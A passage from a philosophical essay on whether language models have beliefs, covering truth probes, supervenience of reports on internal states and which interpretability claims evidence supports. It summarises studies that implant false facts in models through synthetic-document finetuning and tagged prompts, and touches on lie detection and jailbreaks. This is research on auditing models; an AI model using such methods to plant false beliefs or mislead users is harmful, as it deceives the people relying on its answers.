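Philosophers also lack a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers describes two common principles. The first, the information principle, is that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, and probes roughly test this. The second, the use principle, is that a state's content depends on the processing and behaviour it produces, and steering comes closer to testing this. He thinks that information works better for perception and use for abstract concepts, and that a full theory will probably need both. Content may also depend on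 a system's surroundings, in which case even a perfect record of the system's computations would not be enough to determine it.

Chalmers answers the objection that only a mind can have beliefs by saying that interpreters can use a broader notion. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, whether or not it has a mind. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes, and they may be enough to predict and explain what a system does.

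### Representations without settled dispositions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) combine the representational and dispositional approaches, arguing that a system needs both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act in order to have beliefs and desires. They find strong evidence that language models have such representations, but inconclusive evidence that they have such dispositions.

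Their case for representations draws on five conditions from different philosophical theories. The internal states should carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process such as training. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

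Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that the probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves, even if the model did not represent it. Editing the activations helps answer this objection. Chalmers reports that when researchers changed a square from black to white in the model's internal state, its next moves suited the altered board better.

Whether models have the right dispositions depends on whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. Goldstein and Levinstein found behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Geng and colleagues recorded models changing position after debates, which makes stability harder to assume, at least for opinions.

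A more basic objection is that a language model only predicts text. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so was useful. A program trained to predict text could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict. This reply answers an argument against beliefs in language models but does not show that the models have any.

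### Implanting a belief and testing its depth

Researchers can study belief more directly by trying to create one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in language models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, and tested whether the models treated those facts like ordinary knowledge. They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive description of the false fact in the opening instruction, without changing the model's weights. The second, mechanistic editing, changed selected weights to replace one association with another. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true.

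The facts ranged from invented recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- *Generality*: the model uses the fact in tasks that do not mention it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven, and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.
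- *Robustness*: the model keeps the belief when told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it over four turns.
- *Internal representation*: probes score the false fact as they score known truths.

Prompting and training on documents both produced beliefs that generalized, except for the most implausible facts. Mechanistic editing performed poorly throughout. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the implanted fact, but the models trained on documents usually defended it. Making a Qwen model trained on documents reason for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently reduce its belief in the implanted facts.

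Even document training gave mixed results for claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. On a dispositional account, this is an in-between case of belief, and whether the model seems to believe the law depends on which task an auditor chooses.

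Standard truth probes gave different results from the behavioural tests. Whether a fact was implanted by prompting or by document training, the probes usually scored it as true and the original fact as false. A probe could therefore score a claim as true even though the prompted model would abandon it a few turns later. The score may have correctly reflected what the model represented at that moment, but it poorly predicted what the model would say later.

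Slocum and colleagues then made the probe's task easier. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to recognize falsehoods in the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the facts implanted with documents, they missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. However, the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probes may have detected a trace of that style, so their ability to tell implanted facts from real ones does not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted ones.

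Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the effect of document training without a new training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each document preceded by the fact it described inside a marked tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag and measured how often the model acted on it without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When a user pushed back, the belief held up less well than one implanted by training on that fact alone.

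Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers. When the tag contained a falsehood, many of these words appeared in the original model, but the trained model's results were much like those for a true statement. They acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot prove belief. They had also trained one version of the model to stop mentioning the tag, which could raise its score without deepening its belief in the fact.

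Document training puts the false belief itself in the weights. Sutradhar and Roger instead chose a training rate at which the model believed the false facts only when they were in the tag, so the weights hold a readiness to believe whatever the tag contains. Someone who examined the weights without the prompt could not tell which of these facts the model would treat as true.

### Whose belief is it?

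The phrase "the model believes" could attribute a belief to the trained network, the computer running it, the conversation, or a character that speaks in the conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He says that such entities have "quasi-beliefs", meaning that their behaviour can be interpreted in terms of belief, whether or not the beliefs are real.

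An online shopping basket is virtual in a similar way. The shop may store it on several computers and move it between them, but the customer uses one basket throughout. A conversation can also continue on a different server.

The base depends on what we take the believer to be. If the believer is the trained network, its standing beliefs depend on the weights and a wide range of prompts. If the believer is the conversation, its beliefs depend on the weights and everything said so far, and the only relevant prompts are those that could come next. The Gemma network could then have no stable belief about chakras, while one conversation has a true belief and another has a false one. These two conversations would not be a counterexample pair for a base that includes the conversation's text, because their texts differ.

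Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of interactions with LLMs and mostly avoids the harder question of what the user is interacting with. Congdon wants an account that also covers phenomenology, the character of conscious experience. A conversation may be the right unit for predicting answers even if it has no experiences, but on a wide dispositional account of belief, it could not have beliefs without them.

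Characters raise a further difficulty, because several can speak in one conversation. In the scripted argument about consciousness, Gemma's truth readings changed with the side it was playing, which might suggest that each side had its own beliefs. But when Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to speak as historical figures, its answers changed far more than its truth readings. Someone who considers only the Darwin character's answers could conclude that the character believes in the aether. Herrmann and Levinstein's approach would count this as a belief only if the network represented the aether's existence as true and used that representation.

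*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) offers an alternative to ascribing beliefs to chatbots. It treats a chatbot's words as literally meaningless, but meaningful within a game of make-believe that the user joins. "I believe in the aether" would then express a belief only in the way a line in a play does. People could still learn from the chatbot, much as they learn from a measuring instrument, which has no beliefs.

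Detecting lies requires knowing who the believer is, because Cooney and colleagues define a lie by what the model believes. If the network represents the claim that the aether exists as false while its Darwin character affirms it, the statement is a lie if the believer is the network and an honest mistake if it is the character.

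## Does what a system believes or reports depend on anything outside it?

Some of the facts that determine a system's beliefs may be outside the computer, regardless of who the believer is. A search result can change the words a model prints. It does this by changing the model's activations, so a complete recording of them includes its effect. A model's surroundings and history may also affect what its words are about, without changing the words or any of the activations.

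### How tools, memory and other agents affect an answer

Suppose a user asks a model who won last night's match. The model writes a search request, and the program around it runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The network processes them like any other text and then produces an answer. Stored memory works the same way when a program saves notes from earlier conversations and pastes them into a new one. The network also processes messages from other agents as text.

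The search engine therefore has no route to the model's answer that bypasses the activations. Let S be the complete internal state just before the answer begins, W the weights, and E everything else in the world. With a fixed decoding rule,

P(answer | S, W, E) = P(answer | S, W)

The model gives the same probabilities for exactly the same text, whether a newspaper or a forger supplied it. If two search results lead to different probabilities, they must have produced different activations.

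The equation holds only if S comes after the last search result, because two copies of the model that are in the same state before the search can receive different results and then name different winners.

| Base | Does it fix the answer's probabilities? |
|---|---|
| The state before the search | No, because the results could differ |
| The state before the search and the text it returns | Yes |
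| The state just before the answer | Yes |

A task with ten searches needs a larger base at the start. Each request may depend on earlier results, so the base has to include how the search tool would respond to any request the model might make. If the model consults another agent, the base also has to include whatever determines that agent's replies, such as its weights, instructions and tools.

A saved note can also give a system a standing belief that is in neither its weights nor its current activations. Suppose two copies of a model are identical except that one has a file noting that the user is allergic to nuts. Given the same text, their activations match until the program running the model adds the note to the model's input. When the user asks for a dessert, the copy without the file may suggest an almond cake, while the other may avoid it. If the whole system is what holds the belief,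 the file is part of what determines its beliefs.

Software can also change an answer after the model produces it. A filter might replace the answer with a refusal for one user but not another, so that they read different words even though the activations were the same. In that case, the model's output may supervene on its activations while the system's report does not. An auditor making a claim about what users read should treat the filter as part of the setting or the base.

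### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

Philosophers disagree about whether the content of a mental state (what it is about) depends entirely on what is inside the thinker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* frames the disagreement as whether two people who match molecule for molecule could still differ in the content of their mental states. Externalists hold that they could, which internalists deny.

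In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, people on both call their liquid "water" and believe the same things about how it looks, tastes and behaves. Putnam held that "water" nevertheless refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

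Computers make a better example than people, because human bodies contain water and so would differ between the two planets. Suppose developers on both planets train models from the same initial weights on identical texts. The models end up with the same weights, so the same prompt produces the same activations and probabilities in both. If a user asks whether water contains hydrogen, both may answer "Yes". On Putnam's view, the answer is true on Earth, and false on Twin Earth if XYZ contains no hydrogen. Any truth probe would give the same reading for both answers, so it could not classify both correctly.

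In 1979 Tyler Burge described two cases that differ in how other people use a word. In the first, a patient who has had arthritis for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same physical history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments of the thigh. In that community, his word means something else, and the belief he expresses with it may be true.

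Suppose employees at two companies give a language model the same description of a fault and ask whether it is a "critical incident", a term the companies define differently. If neither prompt includes the definition, the model's activations can match and it can answer "Yes" both times. If the model's words take their meaning from the company that uses them, one answer may be true and the other false.

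These cases bear on any proposal to identify a belief with a pattern of activations. Such a proposal implies that the belief's content supervenes on the activations, so one pair of cases with the same activations but different content would refute it. The entry that Bennett co-wrote describes this as a common way to argue against a reduction, because it works even before anyone has proposed the details of the reduction. The argument still depends on accepting externalism.

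An internalist can reply that the two "water" models share a *narrow* content, which depends only on what is inside them. One can describe this content as a rule that maps a system's surroundings to what its words refer to. The rule gives H₂O if the rivers contain H₂O, and XYZ if they contain XYZ. The internal state determines the rule, but the reference also depends on the surroundings. On this view, interpretability researchers could hope to read narrow content from a model, but they would need to look outside it to know whether an answer is true.

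### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

Putnam's argument works only if the word "water" refers to something when a model uses it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that reference does not require having seen, touched or tasted the thing referred to, and that the history of a word may be enough. If so, "water" could refer even when used by a model trained only on text, which has had no such experience.

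The main example is Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which is false, because Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. His message is about Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone, because they don't belong to that community.

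A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read might also belong to that community. Mandelkern and Linzen think its fluent use of the language supports this, but they do not claim to have proved it. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reached a similar conclusion about reference in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, but with a different argument. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever argue that standard externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings to apply to language models. They therefore try to describe a word's history in terms that also fit machines. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may already be enough.

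Ostertag (2025) objects in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history leaves too many candidates for its reference. The history of "water" on Earth involves H₂O and not XYZ, which explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But every encounter with H₂O is also an encounter with oxygen, so the same history does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen. Deferring to chemists does not solve the problem, because they too use "water" in different ways for different purposes.

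Ostertag adds that in Saul Kripke's account of names, a central source for externalism, someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly accepts externalism but holds that reference requires an intention. Someone can intend to talk about water without knowing what it is made of, so Twin Earth does not show that intentions are unnecessary. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that a minimal, implicit intention may be required, and leave open whether language models can have one. If one is required and models cannot have it, the sceptics' conclusion follows even if externalism is true.

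Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists and reject the externalist starting point. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, instead tie reference to whether learning has selected a system's internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. On this view, connecting a language model to a robot would not by itself give its words new reference. The same reasoning suggests that connecting it to a search engine would not either, although the search results could make its answers more accurate.

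Most of the probe experiments do not depend on this dispute. Researchers label a sentence such as "Sound can travel through a vacuum" as true or false by its ordinary English meaning, which it has whether or not the model refers to anything. The dispute matters when someone concludes from a probe's reading that the model has a true or false belief about sound.

### Comparing whole worlds

If what an agent believes depends partly on its surroundings, two agents can match internally and still differ in what they believe. Global supervenience allows for this because it compares whole worlds. In its basic form, it is the thesis that any two worlds with the same overall pattern of base properties also have the same overall pattern of the properties that supervene on them.

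Whether two patterns are the same can depend on how we pair their parts. Leuenberger (2009), in *What Is Global Supervenience?*, imagines a world with a red cube and a blue sphere, and another with a blue cube and a red sphere. If we pair the objects by shape, the worlds match in shape but differ in colour, and if we pair them by colour, the reverse is true.

Philosophers therefore use one-to-one mappings, which pair each individual in one world with exactly one in the other and leave none over. A mapping *preserves* a property if each individual has it exactly when its partner does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three forms of global supervenience, which amount to the following conditions on any two worlds:

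- *Weak global*: if some mapping preserves the B-properties, some mapping preserves the A-properties, but it may be a different mapping.
- *Intermediate global*: if some mapping preserves the B-properties, at least one mapping preserves both the A- and the B-properties.
- *Strong global*: every mapping that preserves the B-properties also preserves the A-properties.

The strong form implies the intermediate form, which implies the weak one.

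For AI systems, a world can be one complete deployment, including its agents, files, tools and surroundings. Unlike a setting, it contains only what actually happens. In the examples below, each agent answers one question, so each agent corresponds to one occasion.

In the first example, two agents exchange reports between worlds. S1 and S2 are internal states, p could be "the log is complete", and q could be "the log has gaps".

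| | Agent a | Agent b |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | State S1, reports p | State S2, reports q |
| World 2 | State S1, reports q | State S2, reports p |

There are only two ways to pair the agents in world 1 with those in world 2:

| Mapping | Preserves states? | Preserves reports? |
|---|---|---|
| a to a, b to b | Yes | No |
| a to b, b to a | No | Yes |

This pair of worlds satisfies the weak form because one mapping preserves the states and another preserves the reports. It violates the intermediate and strong forms because no single mapping preserves both. An auditor who knew only that the weak form held could infer from the states that one agent would report gaps, but not which agent.

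In the second example, a single world contains two agents in the same state S. Agent a reports p and agent b reports q. The definitions also cover comparisons of a world with itself, and again there are two mappings:

| Mapping | Preserves states? | Preserves reports? |
|---|---|---|
| a to a, b to b | Yes | Yes |
| a to b, b to a | Yes | No |

The first mapping preserves both the states and the reports, which is enough for the intermediate form to hold. The second preserves only the states, so the strong form fails.

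A debating service could produce this situation. Suppose it gives two copies of a model the same question, records their states, and then tells one to argue for p and the other for q. If every deployment assigns one copy to each side, the recorded states determine that there will be one report of each kind, but not which copy will give which. If each copy instead drew p or q at random, both might report p in some deployment. No mapping could match those reports with one p and one q, so even the weak form would fail.

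The second example also violates weak individual supervenience, because two agents in one world have the same state but different reports. For properties of single agents, the intermediate form can hold without the strong form only when there is a mismatch of this kind. To see why, suppose the intermediate form and weak individual supervenience both hold. Let f be any mapping that preserves the states. By the intermediate form, some mapping g preserves both the states and the reports. For any agent x, f(x) and g(x) have the same state, so they give the same report by weak individual supervenience. Since g(x) gives the same report as x, so does f(x). Therefore f also preserves the reports, and the strong form holds.

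Another weakness of the intermediate form is that, unlike the strong form, it is not transitive. Reports may supervene on features, and features on hidden states, without reports supervening on hidden states. Leuenberger shows this using examples much like the following. Suppose every deployment has exactly one fastest agent and exactly one most confident agent. Being the most confident supervenes in the intermediate sense on being an agent, since every mapping preserves being an agent and at least one also matches the most confident agents. Being an agent supervenes on being the fastest, since every mapping that matches the fastest agents preserves being an agent. But being the most confident does not supervene on being the fastest, because the fastest and most confident agents may be the same in one deployment and different in another.

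### Kim's objection and a file that nobody opens

Jaegwon Kim objected that global supervenience constrains too little. He imagined a world exactly like ours except that one hydrogen atom in deep space is slightly out of place. Because the two worlds differ physically, the global supervenience of the mental on the physical places no direct condition on this pair. The claim could be true even if nobody in the second world had a mind.

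The same objection applies to AI systems. Suppose two deployments run the same agents on the same tasks and differ only in one letter of a text file that no program opens. If the base includes the file's contents, no mapping between the deployments preserves the whole base, so a global claim allows every agent in the second deployment to give the opposite answer from its counterpart in the first. Strong individual supervenience on the agents' own states would rule this out, because each agent has the same state as its counterpart.

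*In Defense of Global Supervenience* (Paull and Sider, 1992) first replies that a version of Kim's argument also applies to strong individual supervenience. George Bush might have a mindless near-duplicate whose brain differs from his by one atom. Strong supervenience does not exclude this case either, because the two are not exact duplicates. The counterpart for a language model is two internal states that differ in the last digit of one activation but lead to opposite answers. If such cases disqualify global supervenience, they also disqualify strong individual supervenience.

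Their second reply is that Kim considers only two worlds, while a global claim covers all worlds. They rely on an isolation principle: for any object in any world, another world contains only a duplicate of that object, the duplicate's parts, and anything else that must exist if it does. The duplicate has the same intrinsic properties as the original.

To apply this to the two deployments, take everything in each except the file. These remainders match in the base, and by the isolation principle each could exist without the file. There are then two possibilities:

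- The agents still give opposite answers. Two worlds now match in the base and differ in their reports, so the global claim is false. If the global claim is true, the original pair was impossible.
- The agents no longer give opposite answers. The file was affecting them after all, however strange that may seem.

Neither outcome is a case in which the global claim holds but the reports do not depend on the base. The second outcome is also less far-fetched for a computer file than for a distant atom. An unopened file could still matter if it filled the disk and stopped the search tool from saving its results. Engineers can test for this by removing the file from both deployments and rerunning the same tasks, provided they also control for random draws and rounding.

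Paull and Sider strengthen the reply with a general result. If A globally supervenes on B, any statement about how the A-properties are distributed is true under exactly the same conditions as some statement about the B-properties. For example, "at least one agent reports p" would be equivalent to a possibly infinite list of complete descriptions of the base, joined by "or". If Kim's case were possible, the reports would still depend on the base, but in a bizarre way, because the list would include one deployment but exclude another that differed from it by one letter.

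This defends global supervenience as a form of dependence but doesn't make it useful to an auditor. No two real deployments are alike in every file, so she has no matching pairs to learn from. A similar problem arises with the complete internal state of a single model. A global claim based on similarity would help more, and could require that deployments with small differences in the base also have small differences in their reports. This would rule out the opposite answers caused by one letter, and the full disk would count as a counterexample.

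Kim also objected that global supervenience allows two physically identical organisms in our own world to differ mentally. The second example above has this form. Paull and Sider again apply the isolation principle. If the difference is intrinsic to the organisms, then a duplicate of each, alone in its own world, would give two worlds that match physically but differ mentally, so global supervenience would be false. If the difference is not intrinsic, it depends on something outside the organisms. In the debating service, it depends on the instruction each copy receives after the recording.

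### When the global and individual forms coincide

Strong individual supervenience implies strong global supervenience. If a mapping between agents preserved their states but not their reports, some agent would be mapped to one with the same state but a different report, which strong individual supervenience rules out.

The global form does not in general imply the individual form. Kim claimed in 1984 that the two were equivalent, then withdrew the claim after Bradford Petrie described two worlds that violated the individual form but not the global one. Paull and Sider pointed out that Petrie had not ruled out other worlds that would violate the global form too. They gave a different counterexample, which works equally well with agents.

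Suppose the two base properties are saying "some agent has the password" and having the password. The supervening property is saying that sentence truly. In one deployment, agent a says it and agent b has the password, so a's statement is true. In another, agent c is alone and says it without having the password, so c's statement is false.

Agents a and c have the same base properties, but only a speaks truly, so strong individual supervenience fails. Strong global supervenience holds, because any mapping that matches who says the sentence and who has the password also matches who says it truly. The isolation principle gives no counterexample, because an isolated duplicate of a would speak falsely, like c.

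The difference between the two forms disappears under either of two conditions:

- *Both sets contain only intrinsic properties.* Any pair of agents that violates the individual form can then be isolated to give two worlds that violate the global form.
- *The base includes everything definable from its members* with "not", "and", "or", "some", "all" and "is the same as". It then includes being in a world where some agent has the password, so a and c no longer match. Robert Stalnaker proved this equivalence in 1996.

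Under the first condition, Bennett argues that even weak global supervenience implies the strong individual form, and Moyer argues that weak individual supervenience is equivalent too. In the first worked example, if states and reports were intrinsic, an agent in S1 reporting p could exist alone in one world, and an agent in S1 reporting q could exist alone in another. These worlds would match in states but not in reports, which would violate even weak global supervenience. The weak global form can hold when the agents exchange reports only if something prevents them from existing separately with the same reports, such as a service that always produces one p and one q.

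### Why Shagrir prefers the strong global form

Shagrir (2002), in *Global supervenience, coincident entities and anti-individualism*, argues that strong global supervenience is an adequate notion of dependence, but the weak and intermediate forms are not. Under the weaker forms, two worlds can have the same distribution of base properties but differ in which individuals have which supervening properties. In an example from the entry that Bennett co-wrote, weak global supervenience of the mental on the physical would allow a physical duplicate of our world in which Taylor Swift and Peter Singer had swapped mental lives.

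The strong global form also fits anti-individualism, the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings. Strong individual supervenience on internal states conflicts with Twin Earth, because the two models have the same internal states but their words refer to different liquids. A strong global claim can include the rivers and the history of the word in its base, so two worlds alike in all these respects could not differ in what their models' words refer to.

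The supervenience base must include relations as well as properties of single things. Suppose Earth and Twin Earth are in the same world, and a mapping swaps their two models but maps each liquid to itself. If the base contains only properties of single things, the mapping preserves it, because the models match internally. But the mapping does not preserve what each model's word "water" refers to, so strong global supervenience fails. If the base also includes the relation between each model and the liquid its training texts were about, the mapping no longer preserves the base, so it is no longer a counterexample.

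Shagrir's 2009 paper *Strong global supervenience is valuable* is also about relations. Shagrir argues that when the sets include relations, strong global supervenience can express claims about dependence that strong individual supervenience can't, contrary to what philosophers had generally assumed. For example, whether a message can get from one agent to another, directly or through others, depends on the direct links across the whole deployment. Two agents with no direct link may be able to communicate through a third agent in one deployment but not in another.

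Leuenberger objects that strong global supervenience is stricter than what philosophers usually mean by global supervenience. If no two worlds had the same base properties, no pair of different worlds could refute a claim of global supervenience, so one would expect everything to supervene on the base. The strong form can still fail in that case, because it also compares a world with itself. Leuenberger suggests requiring the two worlds to be distinct, among other changes, but concludes that no definition can satisfy every reasonable condition on the concept.

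This strictness helps an auditor. Suppose only one deployment exists, and two agents in it have the same state but give different reports. Under Leuenberger's restriction to distinct worlds, this deployment alone would not count against the claim. But it does refute the unrestricted strong form, so the auditor knows that the base leaves out something that affects the reports.

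## Which interpretability claims does each relation support?

Someone who has recorded a model's activations might draw any of six conclusions from them. The most modest is that the activations contain some piece of information, and the most ambitious is a prediction of what a deployed service will tell its users. Four of the six need a particular form of supervenience and some further evidence, while no form of supervenience is enough to support the other two.

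| Claim | Relation it needs | Further evidence it needs | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Presence*: the information is in the state | The property, such as a statement's truth, supervenes on the state | A simple probe recovers it from new examples, and does worse on an untrained network | The same state with different values of the property |
| *Prediction*: the reading predicts answers in this setting | Weak supervenience of answers on the reading | A rule that takes readings to answers and works on new prompts | The same reading with different answers in this setting |
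| *Transfer*: it will predict them in new contexts or model versions | Strong supervenience over a range that includes them | Equal readings from old and new settings, taken with the same probe | The same reading with different answers in two settings |
| *Control*: changing the reading would change the answer | No form is enough | Edits that change the reading and little else | The answer stays the same after such edits |
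| *Belief*: the system believes or disbelieves what it says | No form is enough | An account of belief, and evidence that some state fits it | The reading follows something other than truth, or the model makes no use of it |
| *Deployment*: the whole system will report a given thing | Strong global supervenience on the whole deployment | A record of its tools, files and filters, and tests of the complete service | Two deployments that match in that record but differ in their reports |

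The claims are roughly in order of how much an auditor has to establish, but a later claim does not always include the earlier ones. An auditor could predict a system's reports accurately without settling whether it has beliefs. The refutation in the belief row applies only if beliefs are internal representations. A dispositionalist would instead look for situations where the system fails to act on the supposed belief.

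A presence claim is trivial for the complete internal state, because that state determines the whole prompt and therefore every property of it. The claim becomes informative when a simple probe can recover the property. One probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a better probe might succeed.

To predict a model's answers from its internal states, the auditor needs to know the rule that connects them, not only that one exists. If a model answered "Yes" whenever the ninth decimal place of a probe reading was even, the answer would supervene on the reading, but a plot of readings against answers would show no visible pattern.

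Claims about a deployed AI service need tests of the complete service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in agent tests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the rate describes the model alone rather than the service customers use.

### Why control and belief need more than supervenience

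A control claim requires that a different reading lead to a different answer. Supervenience does not guarantee this, because readings of 0.8 and 0.9 might both occur with the answer "Yes".

Even a perfect match in both directions between an internal state and an answer would not show that the state controls the answer. For example, a network could compute a number a, copy it into another number c, and then answer "Yes" if a is positive and "No" if a is negative, without using c again. The sign of c would always match the answer, but changing c would not change the answer.

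| Run | a | c | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Unedited | −2 | −2 | No |
| Researcher changes c | 2 | −2 | Yes |
| Researcher changes a | −2 | 2 | No |

In unedited runs, the answer supervenes on both a and c, whatever the prompt, audience or role. Yet changing c has no effect on the answer. In the edited runs, the same value of c, −2, occurs with "No" in one run and "Yes" in another. So if the range of settings includes edits like these, supervenience fails for c but still holds for a. A strong claim over this wider range would support a control claim, but the support comes from the editing, because observing unedited runs, however many, could not have distinguished a from c.

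Belief claims also go beyond the evidence in another way. In Cooney and colleagues' example, the model that calls the sky green might be lying or might only have acquired a reflex. In both cases, a probe could score "The sky is blue" as true, and the same readings could accompany the same answers. The facts about supervenience would then be the same in both cases, so they couldn't show whether the model was lying.

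An auditor might assume instead that the belief itself supervenes on the internal state, so two systems in the same state would have the same beliefs. This doesn't establish which beliefs they have, or whether they have any. The assumption would be true even if no machine had beliefs, since machines in the same state would all lack them. To assess whether a state represents a belief, she could test it against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards.

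A researcher who wants to show that a system disbelieves what it says also has to rule out innocent explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people say false things in jokes, fiction and role play without lying. On the standard philosophical view it describes, deception also requires an intention to give someone a false belief. A mismatch between a truth reading and an answer is not yet evidence of that intention.

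### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims with evidence. It has three levels, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- *Association*: do certain activations occur when the model refuses? If so, a probe can read refusal from that layer.
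- *Intervention*: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, the edit works under the conditions tested. It may fail on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
- *Counterfactual*: on one particular prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change in the activations would have made the model refuse?

Presence, prediction and transfer claims are about association, although transfer claims need observations from more settings. Control claims need interventions, and a claim about why the model gave one past answer is counterfactual. These three levels are listed from lowest to highest, and evidence from one does not establish a claim at a higher one.

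For a single, fully specified edit, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and arithmetic, make the edit, and read the new answer. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for this case. It is harder to show that the model needed a particular component, because another might take over when a researcher removes it. Joshi and colleagues add that a claim of necessity must specify what stays fixed during the removal. It is harder still to show that a component is *the* mechanism, since this means ruling out every alternative.

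They also ran a pilot study of how often papers use wording stronger than their evidence supports. Claude Opus 4.5 read 50 papers with human oversight and compared the level of each claim's wording with that of its method. In 53.5% of 185 claims, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. Typically, researchers had edited activations and then written about "the circuit" for some behaviour, as though no other circuit could produce it. In 12.4% of claims the gap was two levels, as when researchers use a probe and conclude that the model "encodes" a property.

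The figure of 53.5% depends a good deal on the rater. When seven AI models rated the claims using the same instructions, they found a gap in 34.4% to 65.6% of them, and Opus 4.5 itself found one in 41.9%. The study also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as a claim at the highest level in its rating instructions but as a claim of association in its checklist for researchers. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers could misunderstand the wording, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

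### Searching for counterexample pairs

An auditor can test a prediction or transfer claim in six steps:

1. State the base, the report property and the range of settings. The base includes the layer, the position in the text, the probe, and how close two readings must be to count as equal.
2. Fit the probe on separate data, then leave it unchanged.
3. Collect occasions from across the range, with plenty of questions to which the model gives different answers on different occasions.
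4. Pair occasions that have equal readings but different prompts. For a prediction claim, both come from one setting. For a transfer claim, they come from different settings.
5. Compare the answers at temperature zero, and count the pairs that differ.
6. If any differ, look for another difference between the two occasions, add it to the base, and test the larger base on new pairs.

The second step matters because a newly fitted probe is a different base. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared 14 wordings in Llama-3.1-8B. Across them, separately fitted probes had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single unchanged probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

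One counterexample pair refutes an exact claim, and no finite number of matching pairs can prove it. Matching pairs can still limit how common exceptions are likely to be. If a fraction r of all pairs are counterexamples, the chance of finding none in n independent pairs is

(1 − r)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 pairs include no counterexamples, the bound on the rate of counterexamples is 0.99%. With no counterexamples, the bound is 9.5% for 30 pairs and 0.1% for 3,000. If one of the 300 pairs is a counterexample, the exact claim is false and the bound rises to about 1.6%.

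The pairs have to be independent. An auditor with 25 occasions that share a reading can form 300 pairs from them, but one unusual answer would produce 24 counterexamples. Her evidence covers only 25 occasions, so the formula for 300 pairs would give her too much confidence. The same problem arises if all her pairs come from a few conversations.

She also has to choose pairs at random from the settings that the claim covers. Deliberately searching for exceptions, for example by trying many roles and audiences, can refute an exact claim faster, but it doesn't estimate how often exceptions occur in ordinary use. A bound from one population of prompts also does not carry over to another, as the contrast between Gemma's answers to general and chakra questions illustrates.

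### Measuring how nearly a reading fixes the answer

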